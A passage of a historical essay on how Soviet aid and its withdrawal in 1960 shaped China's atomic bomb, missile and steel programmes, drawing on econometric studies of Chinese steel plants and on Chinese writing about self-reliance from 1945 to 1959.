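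The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 13 June 1958, and the Soviets formally handed it over on 27 September. Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng of China's National University of Defense Technology published a study of the technology transfer in 2009. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an essay that relies heavily on their work, cites them for the claim that Moscow never supplied the reactor's initial designs, although it had promised to. However, in a passage of the official history that Ichikawa translates, the editors say that Chinese engineers helped examine the first-stage design and drew up the construction plans themselves. The engineers must therefore have seen much of the design, whether or not they were allowed to keep it.

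The Soviet specialists who came with the reactor probably mattered more than the reactor itself. Evgeny Vorobyev, a close aide of Kurchatov, arrived in May 1957 with about a dozen specialists, who wrote courses and supervised experiments. The Institute of Physics in Beijing then had about 60 nuclear physicists. Shen and Xia, relying partly on an interview with its former head, put the number at 6,000 when Vorobyev left in November 1959. These were almost certainly not all physicists, but the institute had clearly grown enormously.

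Chinese physicists also worked at the joint nuclear research institute that the socialist countries opened in 1956 at Dubna, near Moscow. The Soviet Union paid half the cost and China a fifth. Wang Ganchang, one of the Chinese physicists there, recalled of his Soviet colleagues that "whatever we didn't know, they would tell us". He and Zhou Guangzhao, a younger theorist also at Dubna, later did important work on China's bomb.

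### The plant at Lanzhou

Most of the material for the 1964 bomb depended on a plant that Soviet engineers had designed. A Chinese group went to Leningrad in January 1958 to help with the preliminary design. On 28 May, Moscow announced that it would begin supplying the diffusers, the units that hold the porous barriers, in September. The Chinese minister approved the preliminary design on 30 May. An industrial plant of this type needs several thousand diffusers.

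After June 1959 the managers at Lanzhou expected Moscow to break its word. They concentrated on finishing the main building so that they could install the Soviet machines by the end of the year. According to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service translation, the Soviet specialists inspected the building in December, found it too dirty for the equipment and estimated it needed at least another month. The managers had more than 1,400 people clean it for 24 hours, and installation began on 27 December.

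The official history presents this as a triumph of Maoist enthusiasm and describes toasts to Mao at a banquet. But it also acknowledges that six months after the letter about the teaching model, Soviet specialists were still helping to install the most important equipment in the Chinese nuclear program.

The Soviets were less open about how to run the Lanzhou plant. They refused to take Chinese apprentices at their own diffusion plant, so in September 1958 China began building a training laboratory in Beijing, where visiting Soviet experts taught the future staff. By the spring of 1960, 595 key staff had a preliminary understanding of the technology. That spring, some workers at Lanzhou, caught up in a national campaign for technical innovation, started removing electrical equipment to improve it. Mao stopped this by comparing the plant's staff to children, who must learn to write block characters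 before flowing script.

The last Soviet experts left the site on 3 August 1960, and some of the important technical data was taken away or burned. Chinese teams then spent months checking the plant. They found 1,395 problems but concluded that the design was sound, the main structure well built and the primary equipment complete. Factories across China began making the important components that the Soviet Union had not sent.

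### What the Soviet teachers could explain

In early October 1964, about two weeks before the Chinese test, Khrushchev told a Japanese parliamentary delegation that the Soviet Union had given China everything it asked for and had "kept no secrets". Liu and Liu dispute this. In a passage that Shen and Xia quote, they write that Moscow transferred advanced technology for the experimental reactor but not for the gaseous diffusion plant or the diffusion barrier.

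This seems to conflict with the evidence from Lanzhou, where the main equipment was Soviet. The most likely explanation is that China received diffusers without learning how to make the barriers inside them, the hardest part to make. It could run the plant it had bought but would need its own research to replace the barriers or build a second plant. Khrushchev may have been thinking of the many trainloads of equipment he had sent, whereas Liu and Liu were asking what Chinese engineers could reproduce.

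The Soviets set tighter limits on teaching weapon design. China founded the Beijing Nuclear Weapons Institute in 1958 to receive and study Soviet data on the bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). That June, a small team came from Arzamas-16, the Soviet weapons design center. It included Evgeny Negin, later the center's chief designer, who wrote an account of the mission with Yuri Smirnov. Nikolay Pavlov, a senior official in the Soviet nuclear ministry, had told the specialists to explain how to make an atomic bomb, but their formal orders allowed them to discuss only a design from 1951. Each could lecture only on the part of it he was responsible for. Soviet leaders had rejected a proposal to share a more advanced device.

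Within those limits, the lectures were substantial. Victor Gavrilov covered the general physics, including the blast wave and critical mass (the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction). Negin explained the explosive charge and the principles of its construction. Nikolay Maslov used a drawing to show how the charge fitted into a bomb casing and what the automatic devices around it did. The Nuclear Museum says the delegation left after a decision by Khrushchev in May 1959, but Ichikawa, following Negin, dates the departure to 2 August 1958. By Ichikawa's date, the lectures lasted about six weeks rather than most of a year.

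The rule that each lecturer keep to his own part was a bigger drawback than the age of the design. In an implosion bomb, a change to the explosives affects the core, the timing and everything else, and the Chinese listeners had to work out those connections themselves. The design was complete and had worked in 1951, so a country with no bomb would still have gained a great deal from it. Negin and Smirnov report that the specialists believed the Chinese got all they wanted within Moscow's limits and the range of what the lecturers knew, which is a large qualification.

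Some Soviet advisers said little out of fear. A 1957 report to the Soviet Central Committee described advisers who had gone to China without instructions on what they could disclose. To be safe, they repeated what the Chinese already knew from the newspapers. Vorobyev, by all accounts a generous teacher, struggled to answer his colleagues' questions without revealing the Soviet nuclear submarine program. Nie Rongzhen attributed the restrictions to policy, believing that Moscow wanted China to copy outdated, third-line equipment so that the Soviet Union would stay well ahead.

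### Missiles and a test range

Nie's complaint fits the missile program well. In December 1957, two trains with a total of 60 cars brought R-2 missiles and their equipment to the Chinese border. The R-2 was an improved version of Germany's Second World War V-2, and Soviet forces had already retired it. Qian Xuesen, the American-trained rocket scientist who headed China's missile academy, told the soldiers that it was "not advanced" but would serve as a teaching tool and help them avoid wasted effort.

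The Soviet side sent 103 specialists to teach the use of the missile. They trained the Chinese one to one for the first three months, and then Chinese instructors took over. By 24 July 1958, 1,357 soldiers could operate it. The first Soviet-taught group had only 533 apprentices and 150 probationers, so China was already passing on the training by then.

Four sets of surface-to-air missiles followed in November 1958, along with 95 more specialists. One set went straight to the missile academy for copying. On 7 October 1959 a battalion that the Soviet instructors had trained shot down a Taiwanese reconnaissance aircraft near Beijing. Shen and Xia date the missiles' arrival to after the 1958 crisis, so they go too far when they write that the missiles allowed China to stop Taiwanese air incursions during it. On 5 November 1960, less than three months after the last Soviet nuclear specialists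 left, China launched its first short-range ballistic missile.

Soviet specialists also helped choose and design a missile test range. Fewer details are available about the nuclear test site at Lop Nur, but Nie credited the Soviet Union with a crucial part in test-site construction and the missile program. He had no reason to flatter Moscow, which makes his account more credible.

### Counting projects and people

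The Soviet Union had promised to help with 30 nuclear-industry projects. By September 1960, nine were complete and nine had shut down entirely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. The other twelve were unfinished but had not shut down entirely. Design work was finished or nearly finished on sixteen of the 30, as was equipment supply on thirteen. Where Chinese engineers had not mastered the essential technology, they often had to start over.

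These figures come from Chinese sources, including a former senior official of the nuclear ministry who helped edit the official history, and they give every project equal weight. The timing of China's first bomb depended on the Lanzhou uranium plant, which the official history describes as basically complete when the Soviet Union stopped its aid. The plutonium reactor was little more than an excavated pit with a concrete base, so the Soviet withdrawal set back the plutonium route to a bomb much more than the uranium route.

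Personnel counts are harder to compare. From July 1955 to the end of 1959, 233 Soviet experts took part in the initial design and construction of nuclear plants, and about 260 Chinese received training in nuclear engineering and design in China or the Soviet Union. A Russian source puts the total number of Soviet specialists in the nuclear program at 640, but Yuan Chenglong, a former Chinese vice minister for the nuclear industry, recalled more than 1,000 working in his ministry alone.

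Shen and Xia give both totals but do not reconcile them. The totals probably differ because of who was counted as a specialist. The figure of 233 covers one kind of work and stops before the final year. In 1958 alone, 43 of the arrivals were geologists, whom a count of plant designers would leave out. Yuan, writing about forty years later, may have included technicians who came for a few months to install a single system. The missile instructors served with the armed forces and do not belong in any of these totals.

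### The missing gas

China owned the enrichment plant at Lanzhou but still relied on the Soviet Union, which had sold it the plant, for uranium hexafluoride. The Soviets had promised this material but not sent it, and the plant could not enrich anything without it.

The nuclear ministry decided to build small, improvised production lines while work continued on a full-scale conversion plant. Workers called this riding a donkey while looking for a horse. Chemists converted ammonium uranate into uranium dioxide, then into uranium tetrafluoride and finally into uranium hexafluoride. One institute designed and installed the dioxide line in three months. It began the tetrafluoride line in October 1960 and had it running two months later. The Institute of Atomic Energy made its first acceptable hexafluoride during trials that December.

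China had found a way to make hexafluoride gas within about four months of the experts' departure, though only in small quantities. Starting the plant took far longer. Hexafluoride is radioactive and becomes corrosive on contact with water, so kilometers of piping had to be clean and airtight. The staff had to treat the equipment with fluorine before using it, and none of them had ever run a diffusion plant. They began testing ten machines of different models at the end of 1961 and first produced weapons-grade uranium on 14 January 1964. *The History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in China* gives the same date and an enrichment of 90 percent. The lack of hexafluoride delayed China by months, but the lack of experience probably delayed it longer, because people who had started such a plant before would have known which problems to expect.

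### The implosion calculations

The weapon designers began in the spring of 1960 with very little. The official history mentions published foreign literature and the early design data in some Soviet plans for a research base in Qinghai province. This passage omits Negin's lectures. The lectures were very likely of some use, and leaving them out suits a story of self-reliance.

The designers considered a gun-type bomb, in which an explosive fires one piece of uranium into another, and an implosion bomb, which is harder to build but needs less uranium. Because China lacked uranium, they made implosion their main approach and kept working on the gun type as a backup.

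The Chinese team then had to calculate how a detonation would travel through the explosive, how the shock wave would move into the metal and how far it would compress the core. They used the method of characteristics, which follows disturbances along their paths through a material and works out the pressure and speed step by step. Each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake affects every later result. At first the team had no computer, so its members used hand-operated and electric desk calculators. They divided the day into three shifts for calculating, analysis and rest, and the work took them several months.

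Without measurements from a finished Soviet bomb, the Chinese designers had to find other ways to check their results. Zhou Guangzhao calculated the maximum effect the explosive could have and used this to show that the results were correct. The mathematician Zhou Yulin and colleagues repeated the work on the Academy of Sciences' 104 computer, then the fastest in China, and got the same answer. By the end of 1962 the designers understood the main stages of the explosion.

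Experimenters borrowed an army firing range outside Beijing and melted explosives in a drum because their furnace had not arrived. At the Qinghai base, construction of the neutron physics and radiation chemistry laboratories had not begun by the end of 1962 because the Soviet designs for them never came.

The Chinese designers worked without Soviet advisers, but their knowledge did not come only from Soviet aid and their own work. The American nuclear weapons scientist Siegfried Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Wang Ganchang, who led the work on explosives, had taken his doctorate in Berlin under Lise Meitner, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission. Peng Huanwu, whose simplified equations gave the team its first rough account of the whole reaction, had studied under Max Born. Reed (2008), in *The Chinese nuclear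 tests, 1964–1996*, also credits intelligence gathering for some of the program's speed.

### Did the withdrawal slow the bomb or help it?

Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements it signed with the Soviet Union. A China that wanted the bomb just as much but received nothing from Moscow after 1955 would have had to find its uranium with fewer geologists, train its physicists without Dubna or the Soviet reactor, and design and manufacture several thousand diffusers.

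The plutonium program gives a rough idea of how long that might have taken. China had most of its uranium enrichment equipment before the break and produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. It had to build most of the plutonium line itself and did not produce weapons-grade plutonium until more than four and a half years later. Some of that gap was China's own choice, because the ministry suspended the plutonium work to concentrate on Lanzhou. Mao's Cultural Revolution also began before the work was finished. Shen and Xia are still very probably right about 1964. They do not claim that China would never have succeeded alone, and the evidence does not show that.

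*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the program did not depend on Soviet aid. It cites Liu and Liu's finding that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets left. But this finding concerns whether China still needed help at the end, and doesn't show what China could have done without the previous five years of Soviet aid. The essay also dates the departure to June 1959, which puts the installation at Lanzhou and the training of its staff in the period when China worked alone.

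In Hecker's view, the split put the program on a successful path that would have been "unlikely if it had continued to rely on Soviet help". He is comparing what happened with a China that kept receiving aid after 1960, so his view and Shen and Xia's could both be right. Soviet aid may have been essential up to 1960 and a hindrance afterwards.

Whether continued Soviet aid would have hindered China depends on the kind of aid. If Moscow had kept all its promises, China would have had the teaching model, the hexafluoride and engineers to help start up Lanzhou. It is hard to see how this could have delayed a first test. In June 1959 the Soviets estimated that China was at least two years from producing bomb material, which meant mid-1961 at the earliest. China took until January 1964. The difference of about two and a half years is a rough upper limit on how long the loss of Soviet help delayed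 the uranium, because the estimate was a minimum and famine was also slowing the work.

The lack of a teaching model cannot explain that delay, since a model would not have helped anyone enrich uranium, but it may have slowed the work afterwards. Chinese scientists tested a reduced-scale model of the bomb assembly in November 1963, but did not test the full-size version, still without its uranium core, until 6 June 1964, almost five months after Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium. With a Soviet bomb to copy, the designers might have been ready sooner, but they could have saved at most the nine months between that first uranium and the nuclear test in October. The recall therefore probably delayed the test more than the broken promise to supply the model, which gave Project 596 its name.

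Hecker's claim is stronger if we imagine the aid continuing as it was in early 1960, with slow deliveries and teachers who could not answer questions. Cui and Wang (2025), in *The Soviet Union's understanding and reaction to China's development of atomic bombs*, argue that Moscow never stopped believing China lacked the means to build a bomb, even when it widened its aid in 1957. China could easily have lost years waiting for such a partner, as it had already lost months over the storeroom for the teaching model. The break ended the waiting and gave the leadership a reason to put scarce people, materials and food into the work.

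His claim is also more persuasive for the years after 1964. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first atomic test. The Soviet lecturers had described only a 1951 atomic bomb, so the designers had no Soviet hydrogen weapon to follow, but they had experience from working out the first device themselves. It is plausible, though impossible to test, that a team that had copied the teaching model would have built an atomic bomb sooner and a hydrogen bomb later. China had also started its own weapons institute and diffusion laboratory in 1958, while Soviet aid was still arriving, so it did not need a break with Moscow to begin building its own expertise.

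The timing of the break was fortunate for China. When Khrushchev offered to take all his specialists home in the summer of 1958, workers had not begun the main building at Lanzhou and the first diffusers were not yet due. If Mao had accepted, China would have had a research reactor, some lectures and an empty site. Two years later it had the machines in place and 595 people who knew something about running them. A Chinese leader who knew this history in detail could reasonably conclude that foreign help is worth taking while it lasts, provided Chinese engineers use the time to learn how to replace it.

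## Steel plants cut off in 1960 as a test of dependence

Comparing Chinese steel plants is one way to measure the value of learning from a foreign supplier before it leaves. When the Soviet specialists went home in 1960, some plants had received new Soviet machinery and training, some had only the machinery, and some had neither. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) compares 304 of these plants using records that run to 2000.

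### The 156 Projects and their delays

The plants belonged to the 156 Projects, the large industrial complexes that the Soviet Union helped China build under its First Five-Year Plan (1953–57). The name comes from the number of projects the two governments first discussed. Giorcelli and Li count 139 civilian projects that went ahead, most of them groups of several plants. These were worth about $80 billion in 2020 prices, or about 45 percent of China's GDP in 1949, and the Soviet Union gave none of this as a grant. Steel accounted for 45 percent of the investment. The 304 steel plants, grouped in 20 clusters, were meant to duplicate 14 Soviet ones.

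Each plant was due to receive machinery and blueprints, and then training from Soviet experts, who were to stay for about three years. They would teach engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and production planning, show supervisors how to control quality and manage workers, and train technicians on the new machines.

Almost everything arrived late because Soviet factories had to make the machinery specially and often lacked the capacity, and because fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of it. The experts first had to learn to run machines that were new even in the Soviet Union, and their interpreters were slow to learn Chinese. Planners temporarily installed old Chinese equipment in all the plants so that they could start work.

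Giorcelli and Li illustrate the result with plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, all meant to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. A team of experts reached China in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but was recalled before it could go on to Tangshan. Gardner Clark, an American specialist on the Soviet and Chinese steel industries, visited in the early 1960s. He found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of what they made. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

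Across the industry, 98 plants had received both machinery and training by the time of the break, 91 had received machinery only, and 115 had received neither.

### The comparison

Giorcelli and Li worked mainly from annual reports that China's Steel Association compiled on every plant from 1949 to 2000. They estimated an equation that, in simplified form, is:

log output = plant effect + year effect + β × machinery + γ × training + error

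The plant effect accounts for permanent differences between plants, and the year effect accounts for whatever happened to all of them in a given year. "Machinery" and "training" equal one for plants that received them and zero for the rest. Giorcelli and Li estimated β and γ separately for each year from five years before the transfer to 40 years after it. For plants that received nothing, they counted from the year the transfer was due. β measures the advantage of machinery over no Soviet transfer, and γ measures what training added to machinery. No group received training without machinery, so the value of training alone remains unknown.

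The comparison is fair only if the three groups would have developed alike without Soviet help. Nobody can test that directly, but Giorcelli and Li found no significant difference in the groups' output or productivity trends during the five years before the transfers, when all the plants used Chinese equipment. The groups also had similar workforces, locations, production quotas and expected deliveries. The results hold without the plants in Manchuria, where Japanese companies had built a steel industry before 1945. They also found no sign that the 1959–61 famine, later state investment or better-connected local officials favored one group.

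In the year before the transfer, output was surprisingly similar for about 300 plants spread across China, with a standard deviation within each group of only 3 to 4 percent of the average. Giorcelli and Li attribute this to the identical old equipment, but official Chinese statistics from these decades are often unreliable. Giorcelli and Li defend the reports by pointing out that officials wrote them for internal use, other steelmakers checked them, and customers could verify the tonnage delivered. After the split, officials also had more reason to understate the benefits of Soviet help than to exaggerate them.

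Another possible objection is that Moscow deliberately limited its help. A panel description from the Business History Conference, *Industrial Policy and the Sino-Soviet Alliance from Transnational Perspectives*, portrays Soviet bloc planners as eager to export industrial goods while preventing China from catching up. The three groups would still be comparable if the planners restricted training everywhere, but not if Moscow withheld it from the most promising plants or Beijing steered it toward them. Giorcelli and Li consider steering by Beijing unlikely because the machines, experts and even the interpreters' vocabulary were specific to particular plants.

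All 304 plants lost Soviet support in 1960, so the study cannot show how they would have fared if the aid had continued. It measures how much a plant's performance after the cutoff depended on the aid it had already received. It also leaves out projects that were never built. Heblich, Seror and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial clusters in the long run*, count 35 projects from a later batch, across all industries, that China abandoned because of the split. The break therefore did more harm than any comparison of surviving plants can show.

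### Output over forty years

The table gives Giorcelli and Li's main estimates. Productivity here means how much steel a plant produced from a given amount of labor, equipment and materials.

| Comparison | Early effect | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: machinery only, compared with neither | +12.0% after 7 years | No significant difference | No significant difference |
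| Productivity: machinery only, compared with neither | +7.0% after 6 years | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Output: machinery and training, compared with machinery only | +7.9% after 2 years | +19.1% | +48.7% |
| Productivity: machinery and training, compared with machinery only | +7.6% after 2 years | About +18% | +46.4% |

Steel plants that received Soviet machinery without training were probably still benefiting from it in the early 1970s. Their output advantage peaked after six or seven years, then declined very slowly at first, and was still about 10 percent in the sixteenth year. By the twentieth year the estimate was about 6 percent, too small to distinguish reliably from zero, and it later fell close to nothing.

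The trained plants outperformed the machinery-only plants without using significantly more workers, coke or iron. For the first ten years, their equipment was also worth about the same. After that they acquired more and newer equipment, so the 40-year figure reflects later investment as well as what they learned in the 1950s.

In an early abstract, Giorcelli and Li reported that Soviet technology had "large and persistent effects" and that know-how increased them further. At that stage, they were comparing projects that had received both with projects that China completed alone. In their 2022 working paper, *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, they instead described the effects of machinery alone as short-lived. The finding seems to have changed because they separated plants that received only machinery from those that also received training, since machinery can appear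 to have lasting value when the plants that received it were also trained to use it.

The pattern extends beyond steel, though the evidence is more limited. Using industrial surveys of all 139 projects, Giorcelli and Li found that projects with training produced 41.5 percent more value added in 1985 than those with machinery only. Between 1998 and 2013 the gap was 52 percent. Machinery-only projects did not do significantly better in either period than projects that had received nothing.

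### How trained plants replaced Soviet equipment

Some of the benefits of training came quickly. Soviet experts taught steelworkers to take regular samples of molten iron, which cut the time to determine its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two. Workers could then correct a batch while they were making it instead of scrapping it afterwards. Engineers learned to service machines before they broke down. Five years after the transfer, plants that had received training had less unexpected downtime, scrapped less steel and used less coke per ton of hot metal than plants that had received only machinery.

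Better operation cannot explain why the gap kept growing after the machines were out of date. In the 1960s, steelmakers elsewhere were adopting the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon. They were also adopting continuous casting, which solidifies molten steel directly into slabs or bars for rolling instead of first molding it into ingots. By the late 1960s continuous casting had made the Soviet equipment obsolete.

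China could get little foreign help with the basic oxygen process or continuous casting, because it had broken with Moscow and faced a Western embargo. Even so, twenty years after the transfer, plants that had received training were about 65 percentage points more likely to use the basic oxygen process than plants that had received only machinery, and 78 points more likely to use continuous casting. The machinery-only plants were no more likely to use either technique than plants that had received nothing from the Soviet Union.

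Giorcelli and Li attribute this partly to the content of the training. Soviet experts had encouraged plants to set up research laboratories to find better methods. Trained plants also opened schools for technicians and ran courses for their engineers, which mattered especially during the Cultural Revolution, when most advanced education stopped. Over time, the plants employed more engineers and skilled technicians and fewer unskilled workers. They could therefore train a new generation after the Soviet teachers left, as the missile instructors had begun to do in 1958.

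The plants also needed money and some freedom to spend it, both scarce in a planned economy. They could keep roughly 7 to 16 percent of their profits, or about 8 to 18 million yuan a year on average. Developing the basic oxygen process cost one large steelmaker 26 million yuan, and a continuous casting furnace cost 44 million. A typical plant could save enough for either in about six years if it spent little on anything else. All three groups kept similar shares of their profits, so the trained plants' main advantage was probably knowing what to build.

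When China opened to Western trade after 1978, the trained plants could manage without a supplier, yet they bought more of some foreign goods than the machinery-only plants did. They imported roughly 20 percent more equipment to complement what they had, though about a sixth less to replace it. They also exported 33.9 percent more steel to the West and made 32 percent more steel that met international standards. Their engineers could build on foreign purchases, while the machinery-only plants more often bought replacements for equipment they had never learned to improve.

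### Linked firms and host counties

The benefits of training spread to other firms. The steel clusters included 684 complementary plants that were not eligible for Soviet transfers. Giorcelli and Li linked them to the 304 main plants using data on which industries buy from one another. Links to a machinery-only plant raised a firm's output by about 10 percent but did not significantly change its productivity. Firms linked to a trained plant gained another 20.3 percent in output and 19.2 percent in productivity. They were also more likely to adopt new technology, and they exported more after 1978. Trained plants had offered courses to engineers from related plants, which may explain part of these gains.

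Heblich and colleagues reach a much gloomier conclusion about the places that hosted the projects. They count 149 plants in the program, across many industries, and compare 98 host counties with 98 similar counties that could have hosted a plant but did not. Planners might have chosen places that were going to prosper or decline anyway, so Heblich and colleagues use the military fears of the 1950s. Planners wanted the factories beyond the reach of American bombers and near Soviet and North Korean air bases that could protect them. After the split, Soviet bases became a threat, and this reason for choosing a site disappeared. Because the reason was short-lived, it helps separate the effect of a plant from a county's other advantages.

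In 1982, output per person was 80 percent higher in host counties than in the comparison counties, but by 2010 it was about 20 percent lower. In the December 2022 working paper, Heblich and colleagues had estimated a sharper reversal, from twice as productive to 30 percent less productive. Most of the large plants remained productive and innovative, so the decline was not caused by their failure, but they produced only about 2 percent of their counties' value added in the later data. The other manufacturers in host counties were less productive than similar firms elsewhere, applied for fewer patents and charged higher markups.

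Heblich and colleagues blame overspecialization. Many local firms supplied the big plant or bought from it, and they could do well without innovating. Few other industries developed, and graduates who might have started businesses were more likely to leave. This is also dependence, but on a large local factory, so a county could have suffered in this way even if the Soviet specialists had never left.

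The two studies can both be right about linked firms, where they seem to contradict each other most directly, because they make different comparisons. Giorcelli and Li, who find that linked firms gained, compare firms linked to trained plants with firms linked to machinery-only plants, all within the program. Heblich and colleagues, who find that linked firms lagged, compare firms in host counties with firms in counties outside the program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that productivity is 100 for a typical firm outside the program, 75 for a firm linked to a machinery-only plant, and 90 for a firm linked to a trained plant. In that case, training helped even though hosting a project did harm. The first comparison is the relevant one for deciding what a plant should try to learn from a foreign supplier, and planners need the second to decide whether to build a region around one huge factory.

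Giorcelli and Li also estimate that the projects' benefits to China between 1952 and 1978 were about 2.65 times their costs. That is probably too high, because they count all the value the projects added as a benefit, although some of the same workers and materials would have produced something elsewhere. But the estimate suggests that the aid was worth accepting even though Moscow later cut it short.

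### From steel to the lesson of 1960

The steel results agree with the nuclear record, in which people trained before the break helped finish what Soviet engineers had started. But a steel plant could improve gradually, test its product every day and, after 1978, buy Western equipment. Bomb designers could not buy what they needed in this way, and a single missing material could stop an enrichment plant even if its staff understood the plant well. We therefore cannot use the steel percentages to estimate how many months training saved the bomb program.

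The steel plant results also do not measure Moscow's leverage, because it attached no demands to the recall and there is no record of what China would have conceded to keep the experts. The slow decline of the plants that received only machinery suggests that a threat to withdraw training would have had little immediate force where the machines were already running. Much of the damage came decades later, as those plants failed to modernize, and political leaders in a dispute tend to worry about losses that come sooner.

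The same delay makes it unlikely that Chinese leaders learned the danger of dependence from these plants' performance. In 1960 they could see unfinished projects and departing engineers, but not the 20-year results. For most of the 1960s and 1970s, the plants with Soviet machinery still produced more than those without it. Nie Rongzhen made his recommendation in November 1959, before the recall made any comparison possible.

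## Self-reliance in Chinese texts from 1945 to 1964

In November 1959, Nie Rongzhen advised his colleagues to rely mainly on China's own efforts and treat foreign aid as secondary. He was repeating a party position that Mao had taken in 1945, twelve years before the Soviet Union promised China a bomb. Translators render the Chinese term, *zili gengsheng*, as "self-reliance" or, more literally, "regeneration through one's own efforts".

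### Mao's speeches of 1945

In January 1945 the Communists governed a poor, rural territory in north-western China and scattered bases behind Japanese lines. In *We Must Learn to Do Economic Work*, a speech to model workers there, Mao (1945) mocked Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists for depending on foreigners even for cotton cloth. "We hope for foreign aid but cannot be dependent on it," he told the workers.

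Mao was talking mostly about food. The territory's soldiers and officials took about three-fifths of their grain from the peasants and grew the rest, because otherwise either they or the peasants would have gone hungry. Mao's targets varied by place. Some units in the rear already supplied all their own needs, while units at the front were to cover about half of their spending and those in the guerrilla zones 15 to 25 percent. He was stricter about cotton, iron and paper, which the territory was to produce entirely for itself within two years. So from the start, the degree of self-reliance expected depended on how easily an enemy could cut off supplies.

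In August, Mao (1945) applied the idea to politics in a speech to party officials, *The Situation and Our Policy After the Victory*. The Soviet Union had just entered the war against Japan, and he credited its army with deciding Japan's surrender. But he told the officials that although they had friends abroad, their policy must rest on their own strength. He contrasted this with Chiang, who he said relied entirely on American aid. Self-reliance was thus also a boast that supported the party's claim to be more patriotic than its rival.

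Party editors prepared both speeches for Mao's *Selected Works*. A note to the August speech mentions the abolition of a province in 1955, so they were still working on it at least ten years after he gave it. They may have sharpened some phrases, but they probably did not invent the idea of self-reliance, since the January speech is almost entirely about it.

### With or without Soviet help

Mao took the same attitude to nuclear weapons. At the meeting of 15 January 1955 that approved the program, he said that China must succeed now that the Soviet Union was helping, then added, "We can also achieve success even if we do it ourselves." Two weeks later Zhou Enlai was more cautious, telling the State Council that China was far behind and that he was confident it could catch up because it had Soviet help. Shen and Xia quote both men, but Mao's words come from the official history of the nuclear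 industry, published in 1987, whose editors had good reason to choose a remark that made him look far-sighted. Even so, Mao was confident in the quoted remark that China could manage alone, and he did not suggest that accepting Soviet help might be dangerous.

Nie's statement in October 1956 that missile research would go ahead with or without Soviet aid had a more immediate cause. China had asked Moscow for comprehensive help, but Moscow had just offered little more than training, and Nie was "very disappointed". A report drafted three days after he spoke estimated that at this rate China would need at least seven or eight years to begin missile research and production, and recommended starting an independent program while continuing to negotiate. Two days later, the party leadership accepted the Soviet training places, asked for teachers and sample missiles, and said it still hoped to send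 a delegation to Moscow.

This was hedging, and Nie put real resources into it. China had set up its missile academy on 8 October, four days before he spoke. But he was responding to an offer that was too small. When the Soviets made a much larger one a year later, he told his delegation in Moscow that it would lift the foundation of China's national defense to a new level. The published record doesn't show him mentioning the risk of relying on it.

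Clemens, drawing on the China specialist Alice Langley Hsieh, describes a Chinese decision in 1956 to adopt a transitional military strategy that relied heavily on the Soviet Union. Under a training program of January 1958, the army was to absorb "Soviet advanced experience" and prepare to fight with modern weapons. Clemens takes this as a sign that China expected Moscow to supply those weapons. Self-reliance therefore had little influence on how the army planned to fight for about two years.

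### The change of 1958

Self-reliance returned to Chinese texts in mid-1958, a year before Moscow withheld the teaching model. Mao had begun the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize the country rapidly by mobilizing its whole population. On 17 June, commenting on plans for the Second Five-Year Plan, he wrote that China should depend mainly on its own efforts and seek foreign aid as a supplement, a formula Nie later used. Four days later he told military leaders that China would make atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles. "With ten years of effort, this is entirely possible," he said. Shen and Xia found this speech in the Jilin provincial archive, which makes it better evidence of his thinking at the time than quotations that party historians selected decades later.

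Clemens, working only from what Beijing had published, noticed that the army had dropped the January program that summer and begun to condemn blind reliance on foreign experts and textbooks, naming the Soviet Union. Official statements in early and mid-August added that China should not and could not depend on outside military aid and should do its own research on the newest technology.

The order of these events suggests that the change came more from confidence than from betrayal. Mao wrote his comment five weeks before the Soviet ambassador proposed the joint fleet. The dispute over the radio station had already begun, but Moscow had confirmed in April that it would send the teaching model. Soviet weapon designers arrived in June to lecture on the bomb. Chinese leaders were announcing that they could do without Soviet help while they were getting more of it than ever. The fleet proposal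 probably made the August statements more forceful.

Beijing was still seeking Soviet help with industry in the same month that Chinese officials were telling the public the country could not rely on outside military aid. On 8 August, according to *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, it signed an agreement in Moscow for Soviet assistance in building or expanding 47 plants in metallurgy, chemicals, coal, machine-building and other industries. Soviet organizations were to carry out surveys, research and design work for many of the plants and supply equipment.

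Clemens could use official statements to date changes in the party's position, but they were a poor guide to the reasons for them. He correctly dated the change in military doctrine, then took it as a strong sign that Moscow had refused to meet China's nuclear requests in full. He could not know that Moscow had renewed its promise of the sample bomb that April.

### After the teaching model

At Lushan in July 1959, a few weeks after the Soviet letter, Zhou told Song Renqiong and Liu Jie, who ran the nuclear ministry, that the leadership had decided to "use our own hands and start from the very beginning". Song recorded the remark in a reminiscence published in 1990. It was not literally true, given what the Soviet Union had already supplied. Zhou also told the ministry to cut back some of its projects so that it could concentrate on the most urgent problems, and he called on the rest of the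 economy to support it. The ministry responded with a timetable that called for a breakthrough in three years, command of the technology in five, and bombs in stock in eight.

This was the largest practical change after the Soviet refusal, because in 1956 Chinese leaders had pursued the independent program alongside negotiations they hoped would make much of it unnecessary.

Nie's report of 11 November, "Relying on our own Efforts to Solve the Issue of Materials for New Technology", was narrower than later quotations make it sound. It dealt with the special materials that advanced weapons needed, which China was to make itself as far as possible while still trying to obtain what it could from abroad. Nearly five months after the letter refusing the bomb, Nie had still not given up on Soviet technology. He may have wanted the remaining aid badly enough to keep asking, or he may simply have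 been using the party's standard formula, which included foreign aid as a supplement.

### The quarrel becomes public

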